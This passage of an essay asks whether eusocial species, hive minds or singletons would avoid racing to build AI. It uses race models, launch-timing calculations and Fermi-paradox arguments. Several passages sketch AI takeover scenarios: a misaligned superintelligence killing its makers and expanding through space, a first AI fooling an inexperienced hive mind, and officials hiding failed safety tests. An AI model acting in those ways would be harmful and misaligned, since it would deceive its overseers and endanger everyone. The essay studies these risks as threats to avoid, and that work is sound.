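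The giant supercolonies overseas have few serious rivals, so selfish mutations could spread through them unchecked. None is known to have died out, even after many decades, but that is a short time in evolution. Several branches of the ant family tree have produced species with supercolonies, yet *Societies Drifting Apart?* reports that no such species has a sister species that also forms them. This suggests that lineages with supercolonies tend to die out before they can split into new species. There may be exceptions, such as the yellow crazy ant, whose supercolonies consist of close relatives and so give selfish mutations less advantage.

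If competition does keep supercolonies cooperative, one that conquered its whole planet would have no competitors left, and its cooperation would decay. It would have time to build AI first if the decay took a hundred thousand years, but perhaps not if it took a thousand.

### Relatives in an AI race

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can give a rough idea of how much kinship might reduce the danger. They didn't apply it to relatives, so the illustration below is ours. We assume that each team values a rival's success in proportion to their relatedness, r, so their enmity, e, is 1 − r. The table gives the chance of disaster for five teams when µ, the importance of skill, is 1.

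| Rival builders | r | e | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, such as members of different colonies | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Honeybee workers from one colony | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Full siblings, as in many termites | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Ant or bee sisters whose mother mated once | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Clones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

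Honeybee workers from one colony would be only slightly safer than strangers, because moderate kinship does little to reduce the risk. The risk falls quickly once relatedness (r) exceeds 0.5, and it reaches zero at r = 0.8 if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability.

The result depends even more on whether the builders share a colony. Five clones from the same colony would run no risk, but five builders from five different colonies would face an 80 percent chance of disaster. This would be true even if every colony consisted of clones, because the builders would still be unrelated.

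Suppose there are six teams, three from each of two clonal colonies. Each team has no enmity toward the two other teams from its own colony and complete enmity toward the three from the other, an average of 0.6. If no team knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster is 72 percent, compared with 83 percent if the six teams came from six colonies. But clones would have little reason to keep three separate teams. If each colony merged its teams into one, only two teams would remain, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50 percent. So eusociality might reduce the risk mainly by reducing the number of competitors, since the remaining ones could be just as hostile to each other.

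The assumption that enmity equals 1 − r can fail in both directions. Members of an Argentine ant supercolony get along far better than their relatedness implies, and so do honeybees that police each other. But relatives can also be fierce rivals. When Mehmed III became the Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had 19 of his brothers and half-brothers strangled. Hamilton's rule allows for this, because an animal that kills a half-brother (r = 0.25) still benefits overall if it gains more than a quarter of the fitness the victim loses.

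Relatives are especially likely to become rivals when they compete mainly with each other. *Limited dispersal and an unexpected aggression pattern in a native supercolonial ant* notes that local competition between relatives can cancel the benefits of cooperating. If five sisters are the only candidates to become queen, helping one mostly hurts another, so kinship gives them little reason to help each other. An AI race within a single colony could work the same way if the winner would control the colony forever.

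### Could a eusocial species build AI?

Eusocial animals do several things that technology requires. They divide labor, build large structures and gather in enormous numbers. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food, and their ancestors were farming tens of millions of years before humans were. But eusocial animals have never developed anything like a machine, and their way of life may be part of the reason.

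One obstacle could be a lack of intelligence. If Kershenbaum is right that humanlike intelligence evolved mainly to handle social life, ants have had little need for it. An ant does not recognize its nestmates individually, so it has no friendships or feuds to keep track of. A species with very harmonious colonies might never become intelligent enough to build AI. Another obstacle is that workers often have little time to learn. For example, Argentine ant workers in the laboratory live less than five months on average.

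Neither obstacle applies to the naked mole-rat, a eusocial species that can live for more than 30 years and recognizes other members of its colony individually as well as by a shared odor. But its colonies have at most about 300 members, far fewer than those of most ants. A species that combined the mole-rat's long life and individual recognition with the numbers of ants might have a better chance.

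Its colonies would also need a way to exchange ideas. Humans have often learned new techniques from foreigners through trade, migration or marriage. Ant colonies are closed to outsiders, and a worker that brought an idea to another colony would probably be killed. A colony of millions could perhaps invent a great deal by itself, and it could copy what it saw its enemies using. But if technology spread only through spying and conquest, colonies would be experienced at both by the time they could build AI.

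### Are humans eusocial?

In *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), the biologist and ant expert Edward O. Wilson argued that humans are eusocial, which would mean that a eusocial species has already developed advanced technology. He pointed out that several generations of humans live together, divide their labor and make sacrifices for the group. He traced this way of life to campsites, which early humans defended and returned to much as ants do with a nest.

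Most biologists use a narrower definition, which excludes humans because nearly all people can have children and nobody belongs to a sterile caste. West and colleagues say humans have not formed a fully integrated eusocial society, since we can reproduce without our group and have plenty of conflict within it. However, Kevin Foster and Francis Ratnieks suggested in 2005 that humans could be eusocial under a broad definition, because women usually live for decades after menopause and often help raise their grandchildren.

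Wilson also disagreed with most of his colleagues about why eusociality evolves. In 2010 he, Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita argued that close relatedness is more a consequence of eusociality than a cause. More than 130 biologists signed a reply defending Hamilton's approach. If Wilson is right, relatedness would be a poor guide to how AI builders in another eusocial species would treat each other.

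If humans are eusocial, then a eusocial species is racing to build AI now, and eusociality does not prevent such races. If we aren't, Earth has no technological eusocial species to learn from. Wilson's theory also gives a reason to expect eusocial species elsewhere to race. He believed that people became so cooperative largely because cooperative groups defeated selfish ones. If he was right, a species that became eusocial in the same way would have a long history of conflict between groups before it built computers.

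## Civilizations with a single decision-maker

A civilization with a single decision-maker would have no rival to race against. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares wrote that a species with a hive mind would probably find it easier to make its AI safe, because it "wouldn't need to rush". He also guessed that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

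Soares calls this a wild guess. He thinks alignment is hard but not extremely hard, and that many species will be smarter or better coordinated than ours. He would have guessed lower if humanity, the only species he can observe, didn't seem so determined to destroy itself. But we can't infer from the guess how much unity helps. If a quarter of species were united and failed 10 percent of the time, and the rest failed 40 percent of the time, 32.5 percent of all species would fail. The share would be about the same if every species, united or not, had a one-in-three chance of failing.

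### Three kinds of unity

The bodies of a hive mind would share one mind, so they could not disagree about AI. Radio might hold such a mind together across a planet, since a signal can reach the far side of the Earth in about 0.07 seconds. But natural selection requires variation, so hive minds that evolved by selection would have had competitors. Each of them could build AI, and the species would escape a race only if one hive mind had absorbed or outlived the rest.

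A singleton is a looser kind of unity, since its members can still want different things. Bostrom would count as singletons a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a society of near-identical copies of a brain emulation, a software model of a particular brain that behaves as the original would. An emulation's owner could copy it a million times, and copies willing to die for a shared cause would form what Shulman calls a superorganism. Different experiences might gradually give the copies different values. To prevent this, each copy could agree to let a fresh copy of the same saved state replace it after a short time. Such copies could cooperate without courts or contracts. But a civilization that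 can run emulations has already built machines as intelligent as its members, so this unity would come too late to prevent a race to build them. It might still prevent a later race to build far more intelligent ones.

Each kind of unity removes a different premise of the argument for a race. A hive mind with a planet to itself is the only builder. Copies may work in several teams, but the teams aren't rivals. A singleton can contain several rival builders, but it can enforce an agreement between them. In all three cases, building AI carefully still takes longer.

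Unity inside a group can also make it more dangerous to other groups. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might accept the losses because it could replace its dead with new copies. Shulman also suggests how two superorganisms could keep a treaty. Joint teams of inspectors, copied from both sides, could search everywhere for violations and then revert to a state saved before the inspection, so that they could not carry secrets home.

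### What waiting would cost

A lone decision-maker that cares about everything its civilization could ever achieve would lose something by waiting, because the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light-year per year, so the region loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies. The loss would reach 1 percent after 50 million years and about 20 percent after a billion.

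Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible human lives, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. Yet he concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

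The AI built by the builders described earlier fails 10 percent of the time if they are careful and 40 percent if they are hasty. Even if being careful took a billion years, 80 percent of what is now within reach would remain. A careful civilization could therefore expect to end up with 72 percent of what is now within reach (0.9 × 0.8), compared with 60 percent for a hasty one.

### Why it might hurry anyway

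Many decision-makers would care more about those already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for them. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured aging could save many of those who lived to see it. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is how long they would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

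(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. This compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait for AI to become safer, Bostrom finds that the best delay is often between a few months and a few years.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the danger of launching an AI against the dangers of waiting. By this reasoning, a civilization should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises its chance of success by a larger proportion than is lost through the delay. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 40 percent and safety work reduces it by a twentieth each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 60 to 62 percent, a gain of about 3 percent, and later years add less. The table shows the best wait we calculated for several losses from delay, each taken alone.

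| What waiting costs | Loss per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies move out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 360 years | 4 in a billion |
| Members die, with 1,000 years left on average | 0.1% | 59 years | 2% |
| Some other disaster may end the civilization | 1% | 17 years | 16% |
| Members die, with 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 4 years | 33% |
| The ruler values each year 3% less than the one before | 3% | 19 months | 37% |

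The technology is the same in every row and there are no rivals, yet the best wait ranges from 19 months to 360 years. The impatient ruler in the last row launches at a risk of 37 percent, which is hardly better than the 40 percent that the hasty builders accept. If waiting cost more than about 3.4 percent a year, as it might during a terrible plague, the civilization would do best to launch immediately. (The calculation treats life before AI as worth little compared with life after it. If life is already good, the best waits are longer.)

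A hive mind that kept replacing its worn-out bodies would never die of old age, so it would have one less reason to hurry. An elderly dictator with ten years left to live would have that reason, because launching AI at any risk below 99 percent would increase his own life expectancy. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity. An elected world government might not be very patient either. A participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived.

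In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to critics that he was examining one moral view and would not endorse it all things considered. In his models, the best wait is also longer for people who dislike risking the years they already have.

Even an impatient single decision-maker would have an advantage over builders in a race. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after an AI becomes powerful enough to launch, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and pausing before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A lone builder could pause for as long as its tests kept going badly, while rivals would find it very hard to pause when they were so close to winning.

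### Mistakes with nobody to correct them

Patience does little to protect a decision-maker that doesn't know it is in danger. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a 6-megaton explosion but got 15 megatons, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers were among the best in the world, and an AI's makers could be just as wrong about what they had built.

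Bostrom warns that a singleton exposes a whole civilization to the mistakes of one decision-maker. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other states can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to more successful neighbors. None of this can happen under a world government, because there are no other states.

But this kind of correction works best on mistakes that mainly hurt whoever makes them. If one state's misaligned AI destroyed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, and each additional builder would be another chance to make the mistake. Suppose each builder has a 10 percent chance of badly underestimating the danger and deploying an AI that causes a disaster. With five builders who err independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Rivals improve safety only if they expose one another's errors before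 deployment. A united civilization could get the same benefit by paying independent teams to find faults in its AI, and Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself.

Near-identical copies would struggle to catch one another's mistakes. If ten independent inspectors each have an even chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. Ten identical copies looking at the same evidence will probably all find the flaw or all miss it, so the chance that all ten miss it stays close to one half.

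A hive mind might share this weakness, and after a million years alone, it might also be out of practice at dealing with other minds. It might never have had to ask whether someone was lying. Its first powerful AI could be the first other mind it had met in all that time, and the AI might be able to fool it very easily.

A singleton can contain many independent minds, and its ruler depends on them to report the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government took grain as though the reports were accurate, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. Officials running a world government's AI program might hide failed safety tests for similar reasons. If the first to finish could expect a promotion, the officials would race each other, even if their ruler had no rivals and saw no need to hurry. The ruler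 could stop this race but might not find out about it in time.

### Rivals among the stars

A united planet may still have competitors elsewhere. Bostrom does not count a world government as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations are within reach.

Colonies could divide a united civilization. A radio message takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star. A hive mind that spread that far would probably become several minds. Ord notes that a civilization's values may drift as it spreads, and that keeping distant outposts in harmony would be difficult. Shulman worries that competing colonists would end up spending nearly all their resources on expanding faster. A civilization that settled other worlds before it built powerful AI might still face a race. A ruler who saw the split coming might also launch an AI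 early, while still the only decision-maker.

Alien civilizations are a more remote threat. Soares gives them as one reason humanity should eventually build superintelligence. He guesses that if humans could never build it, aliens or their AI would have an 80 percent chance of overpowering us in the end. A united civilization that reasoned this way would again have rivals, even if it had never seen them.

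But this would be a very slow race. Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, so a meeting could be hundreds of millions of years in the future. He also expects that by then both sides would have the best technology physics allows and would gain more from trade than war. His argument gives a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but little reason to build it this century.

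Civilizations might also compete for territory. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival and travel speed* (2021) models domains that grow at a constant speed until they meet one another or the expansion of the universe isolates them. Suppose a civilization has rivals on every side, 500 million light-years away, and all of them are about to expand at almost the speed of light. Their frontiers will meet halfway. For each year the civilization delays, its frontier will end up half a light-year closer to home, and it will lose about one part in 170 million of its territory. This is about 30 times the loss from cosmic expansion, but it would reduce the best wait in the table only from 360 years to about 290. If the rivals were 10 light-years away, the civilization could not delay even one year without losing more than a quarter of its territory.

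Distant rivals hardly matter, but a ruler may not be able to tell whether any rivals are close. Ord points out that an expanding civilization could put off all visible activity and stay hidden until it arrived. A ruler might therefore launch an AI too soon out of fear of a neighbor that doesn't exist. The ruler also couldn't try to negotiate with a civilization it hadn't found, as rival states can with each other.

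### The price of unity

A species like ours would have to create the unity that a lone hive mind has by nature. Bostrom (2019) considers what this might take in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at governing itself. Bostrom describes two general remedies: policing effective enough to stop almost any individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake.

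To show how far such policing could go, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. If the tags cost about $140 per person per year, supplying everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of global economic output.

Whoever controlled such a system could also use it to crush all opposition. Bostrom says he will discuss the drawbacks very little, but he warns readers not to assume they are minor. Technology could also make a tyranny last. Past dictators have died, and their guards have sometimes changed sides. Shulman describes how a regime could staff its police with copies of one loyal emulation, up to one per resident, and keep replacing them with fresh copies before their loyalty could fade.

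The builders' example shows roughly when unity would be worth this danger. Suppose unity reduces the risk of an AI disaster from 40 percent to 10 percent but brings a probability q of permanent tyranny, and suppose tyranny is as bad as a disaster. Unity is then better only if the chance of avoiding both, 0.9 × (1 − q), is more than the 0.6 chance of avoiding disaster without unity, so q must be below one in three. If alignment is so easy that unity reduces the risk only from 2 percent to 1 percent, q must be below about 1 percent. These figures also assume that unification is peaceful. A state that tried to conquer the others to prevent an AI race could start a world war.

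Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression can create the people it is supposed to stop. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. His main example is fictional, so it can't show how large the effect is. Surveillance that stopped 99 percent of attempts would increase the number that succeed only if it also made attempts more than a hundred times as common.

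Oppression could still bring back an AI race, because an oppressed group might see an AI of its own as its only chance of freedom, even if it did not hate humanity. The group would have to build the AI secretly and quickly, before the police found it.

A world authority could avoid much of this by controlling AI and little else. Bostrom notes that a singleton might only enforce a few background rules and otherwise let its members live as they liked. The authority could leave people's homes alone while powerful AI still needed large data centers, but once AI became easy to hide, it would have to watch everyone. A civilization would therefore give up far less freedom if it united early.

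## What the silence of the sky can tell us

Astronomers have found no trace of any other civilization. The sky would look just as empty if nearly all civilizations raced to deploy AI and died as a result, so the silence might seem to be evidence that every civilization races to deploy it.

### Fermi's question and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked some colleagues over lunch, "Where is everybody?" According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times as old. Any spacefaring species has therefore had plenty of time to reach Earth.

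In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson lists nine steps from a suitable star to a civilization that spreads through space and visibly changes it. Humanity has reached the eighth. Nothing in the visible universe seems to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. Hanson calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter. If the hard step was the origin of life, we are already past it. But Hanson warns that the easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects are.

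Hanson (2010) also estimates the filter's size in *Beware future filters*. We can see more than 10²⁰ old stars, and none has produced a visible civilization, so the odds against any one star producing one are at least 10²⁰ to 1, or 20 factors of ten. A race to deploy dangerous AI that destroyed 99 of every 100 civilizations would account for only two of those factors, so something else would have to explain most of the silence.

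Some scientists doubt that the silence needs much explaining. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled, because they have searched so little of the sky. They also question whether our evolution included any very improbable steps. Complex cells and animals may have appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become habitable for them. If so, civilizations could be more common than Hanson's early steps would allow, and a filter in our future would have to account for more of the silence.

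### Garrett's proposal

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys civilizations before they can settle other planets. He expects competing groups to weaponize AI even before it becomes superintelligent. Automated military decisions could then turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. A civilization that avoided this might later build a superintelligence that regarded its makers as a nuisance and killed them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Colonies on other planets could survive such a disaster and learn from it, but AI is advancing much faster than space travel.

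Garrett infers that a technical civilization typically lasts only 100 to 200 years. He estimates how many should exist at once with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which civilizations arise by the time they last. If one arises in the galaxy every hundred years, which is an optimistic assumption, only one or two would exist at any time, and we would be very unlikely to detect another.

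But much longer lifetimes would also fit the silence. If civilizations lasted 10,000 years, the galaxy would contain about a hundred of them among more than 100 billion stars, and we could easily have missed them all. Garrett acknowledges that biologists often consider intelligent life many orders of magnitude rarer than he assumes. If the galaxy produces one civilization every 10 billion years, we are probably alone in it whether or not AI is dangerous.

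Suppose silence is certain if every civilization races to deploy dangerous AI and dies, and 90 percent likely otherwise, because life may be rare and the search has barely begun. Someone who began with even odds on the two possibilities should then raise the chance of universal, fatal racing from 50 to 53 percent. The silence is also stronger evidence that civilizations die than that they race. A civilization with a single AI builder would fall just as silent if its AI killed everyone, and Garrett's account depends at least as much on AI arriving before space colonies as on rivalry.

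### Would the AI be visible?

A misaligned AI might outlive its makers and spread through space. Discussing what might destroy us, Hanson wrote in passing that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." Lewis (2015) argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* that if many civilizations like ours had fallen to expanding AIs, we should see those AIs, or they should already have destroyed us. So the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect AI to be the main danger there.

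The objection assumes that a misaligned AI would try to expand. Many AI researchers expect this because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. Olson (2016) points out in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that even if advanced aliens tended to be monks with no interest in wealth, their accidents with superintelligence might be among the largest things we could observe.

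Some disasters, however, would leave nothing to expand. The nuclear war Garrett describes would destroy the machines along with their makers. Dougan (2026, *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*) suggests that AIs will never be conscious and will stop working once nobody is left to use them, though he expects civilizations to die out from falling birth rates, not from AI. An AI might also have a very modest goal, such as keeping its own reward signal at its highest value. Vallstrom tentatively suggests that even evolved super-AIs might not spread very densely.

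An AI could also expand inconspicuously. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that launching a 10-kilogram probe at 1 percent of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about nine hours of sunlight on one square kilometer of solar collectors near the Earth. Such a probe could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Astronomers have looked for galaxies that glow with the waste heat of huge industries and found no obvious cases, but they would not have noticed small probes. Ivliev doesn't think this explains the silence. If expansion takes so little energy, a single old civilization could have sent probes everywhere, and we have found none in the solar system either, though few people have looked.

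A reader commenting on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum version of Lewis's essay, proposed that the sky looks empty because expanding AIs travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. At 99.9 percent of the speed of light, an AI from the far side of the galaxy would arrive only about a hundred years after we could first see it set out, so civilizations would see empty skies until shortly before their destruction.

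Another reader replied that if such AIs were common, they would have taken most of the available planets long ago, and nearly all civilizations that saw an empty sky would have arisen early in the galaxy's history. We arose late, since billions of the galaxy's stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so our existence under an empty sky is evidence against this explanation, as long as those older stars had planets suitable for life.

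The objection is strongest against the outcome that many AI researchers fear most, a powerful AI with large ambitions. It does not rule out that most civilizations race and that their AIs fail, stay home or destroy themselves in a war.

### How many exceptions a filter can allow

Bostrom, in *Where are they*, describes the filter as so strong that even billions of chances produce nothing we can detect. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, uses this to rule out several popular candidates for the filter. Global warming or nuclear war might destroy many civilizations, but some would surely escape. He also finds it hard to believe that unfriendly AI would stop almost every civilization. A reader replied with the example of a planet-sized hive of obedient ant-people, whose queen is so cautious that she colonizes the galaxy without trying any dangerous new technology.

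The table gives the chance that we would see no other civilizations under three assumptions: every civilization that races to deploy dangerous AI dies, some don't race because they are united or unusually careful, and we would see any that don't race.

| Civilizations that could build AI | 1 in 100 exempt | 1 in 1,000 exempt | 1 in a million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
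| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 37% |

If one civilization in a hundred doesn't race to deploy dangerous AI, we should expect ten exceptions among a thousand civilizations, and the chance of having no exceptions is only about 1 in 23,000. In that case, racing can't explain why a thousand civilizations are all silent. It could explain the silence of ten, but if only ten have ever existed, their rarity already explains most of the silence.

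The race would also have to be deadlier than most people expect. If a hasty builder's AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, as in an earlier example, about 600 of a thousand racing civilizations would survive. Each race would have to be fatal more than 99.9 percent of the time for there to be an even chance that none of the thousand survived.

But a civilization that avoids the race may not become visible. If only one in ten of those that avoid it spread conspicuously, the chance of seeing none among a thousand civilizations would rise from 0.004 percent to 37 percent. Hanson expects civilizations to expand because a few adventurous members are enough, as long as the society is competitive enough to let its members act on different views. A world government could prevent a race, but it could also forbid its members to leave, so Hanson's argument applies least to the civilizations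 best placed to avoid one. Ivliev replies that every such government would have to forbid expansion for the sky to stay silent, and even a cautious one might want a backup of its people and knowledge near another star.

United civilizations may be fragile in other ways. In *Group organisms and Fermi paradox* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines technological societies merging into planet-wide organisms, which could die of a disease, a bad bet on next year's harvest, or suicide. One reader objected that such a well-coordinated creature could plan for these risks. Schwitzgebel answered that it would have no history of competition with others like it to make it a good judge of long-term danger, and that a single serious misjudgment could kill it. He considers this at most part of an explanation for the sky's silence, since it would be surprising if every united civilization collapsed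 quickly.

### Small risks shared by many

An AI race is a single test, which some civilizations should pass by luck. A danger that returned every year would leave far fewer survivors. In Sotos (2018), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, a civilization has E actors who could each destroy it, and each does so with probability P in any year. The chance that it lasts y years is

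(1 − P)ᴱʸ,

and half of all such civilizations are gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years.

If each civilization has a million actors, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying it, half of the civilizations are gone after 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ is left. With only one such actor per civilization, it would take 700 million years to lose half. Sotos, a physician, is mainly concerned with engineered microbes. He found that almost 180,000 people had each published at least five papers involving genetic techniques in eight years, which suggests how many people might one day have the skill to make a deadly microbe. He adds that machine intelligences could count as actors too.

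The actors in Sotos's model don't gain by going first, and they may act out of hatred, stupidity or carelessness. The model therefore offers an explanation of the silence that doesn't need a race. It also works better than the race if some civilizations escape by luck, because a civilization that survives this year faces the same risk next year.

Yet the model is sensitive to differences between civilizations. If one in a thousand limited the dangerous knowledge to a thousand of its members, its yearly risk would be a thousand times smaller. About 95 percent of these civilizations would still exist after 56,000 years, so the overall survival rate would be roughly one in a thousand instead of one in 10²⁴. The result also depends on civilizations going a very long time without settling other stars. If they could do so within 1,000 years of acquiring the technology, 37 percent would survive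 long enough to settle them. Sotos treats each settled planet as a separate civilization and expects the dangerous technology to come well before the colonies.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Humanity's survival through ice ages, plagues and about 80 years with nuclear weapons is weak evidence that civilizations are tougher than these models allow. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Kristian Rönn, who wrote a book about how competition rewards harmful behavior, imagines ten billion sealed rooms, each containing life. In every generation, a "kamikaze gene" may appear that makes its carriers use up everything in their room. After 126 generations, life remains in only one room. Its inhabitants could wrongly conclude from their unbroken history that life is safe, because they can't see the rooms where it died out.

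Rönn's result requires each room to have a one-in-six chance of dying out in each generation, which leaves about one surviving room (10¹⁰ × (5/6)¹²⁶ ≈ 1). He writes instead that a sixth "of the population" is born with the gene in each generation. If each newborn had a one-in-six chance of carrying the gene, and one carrier could ruin a room of a hundred, only about 120 rooms would survive the first generation and almost certainly none would survive the second.

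The inhabitants learn little from their ancestors' survival, because anyone alive to check would find that their ancestors survived even if the rooms were perfectly safe. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, make the same point about species in general.

Survivors can also underestimate the risk of milder catastrophes. Suppose half of all inhabited planets suffer a huge asteroid impact, and only one in ten of those planets recovers. Out of 100 planets, 50 are never hit and 5 recover, so survivors find evidence of an impact on only 5 of 55 planets, or 9 percent. They would conclude that impacts are less than a fifth as common as they really are. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, calls this bias anthropic overconfidence.

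Even the time a past success took can be a poor guide to its difficulty. Hanson imagines a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks, which would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average without a time limit. He almost always fails, but when he succeeds, he spends an average of 0.20 hours on the third lock and 0.24 hours on each of the last two. A successful burglar couldn't tell from these times that the fifth lock was ten times as hard as the fourth. Similarly, the time our ancestors took to become intelligent doesn't directly show how hard it was.

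Rönn uses the rooms to support the Fragility of Life Hypothesis, the idea that evolution tends to produce the means of its own destruction. He points to colonies of bacteria that died out after freeloaders evolved, and to the microbes that poisoned many organisms with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago. But life survived, and Rönn admits that a sufficiently diverse living world may be very hard to wipe out. The rooms show only that our survival is weak evidence against fragility, not that life is fragile.

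Survivors can learn more from facts that would differ if the danger were greater. Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's age to estimate how often catastrophes from space destroy whole regions of the universe. If they were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough for observers to evolve before a catastrophe struck. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that such catastrophes strike a given planet less than once in a billion years.

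Survivors can also learn about their own room if they know that rooms differ. If one room in a hundred carried no risk, 100 million safe rooms and about one dangerous room would remain after 126 generations, so an inhabitant could be almost sure of living in a safe one. A long peace might similarly suggest that a civilization is good at handling the dangers it has already met. But a misaligned AI can't threaten anyone until somebody can build it, so a civilization that is about to lose control of its AI may have as long and peaceful a history as one that never will.
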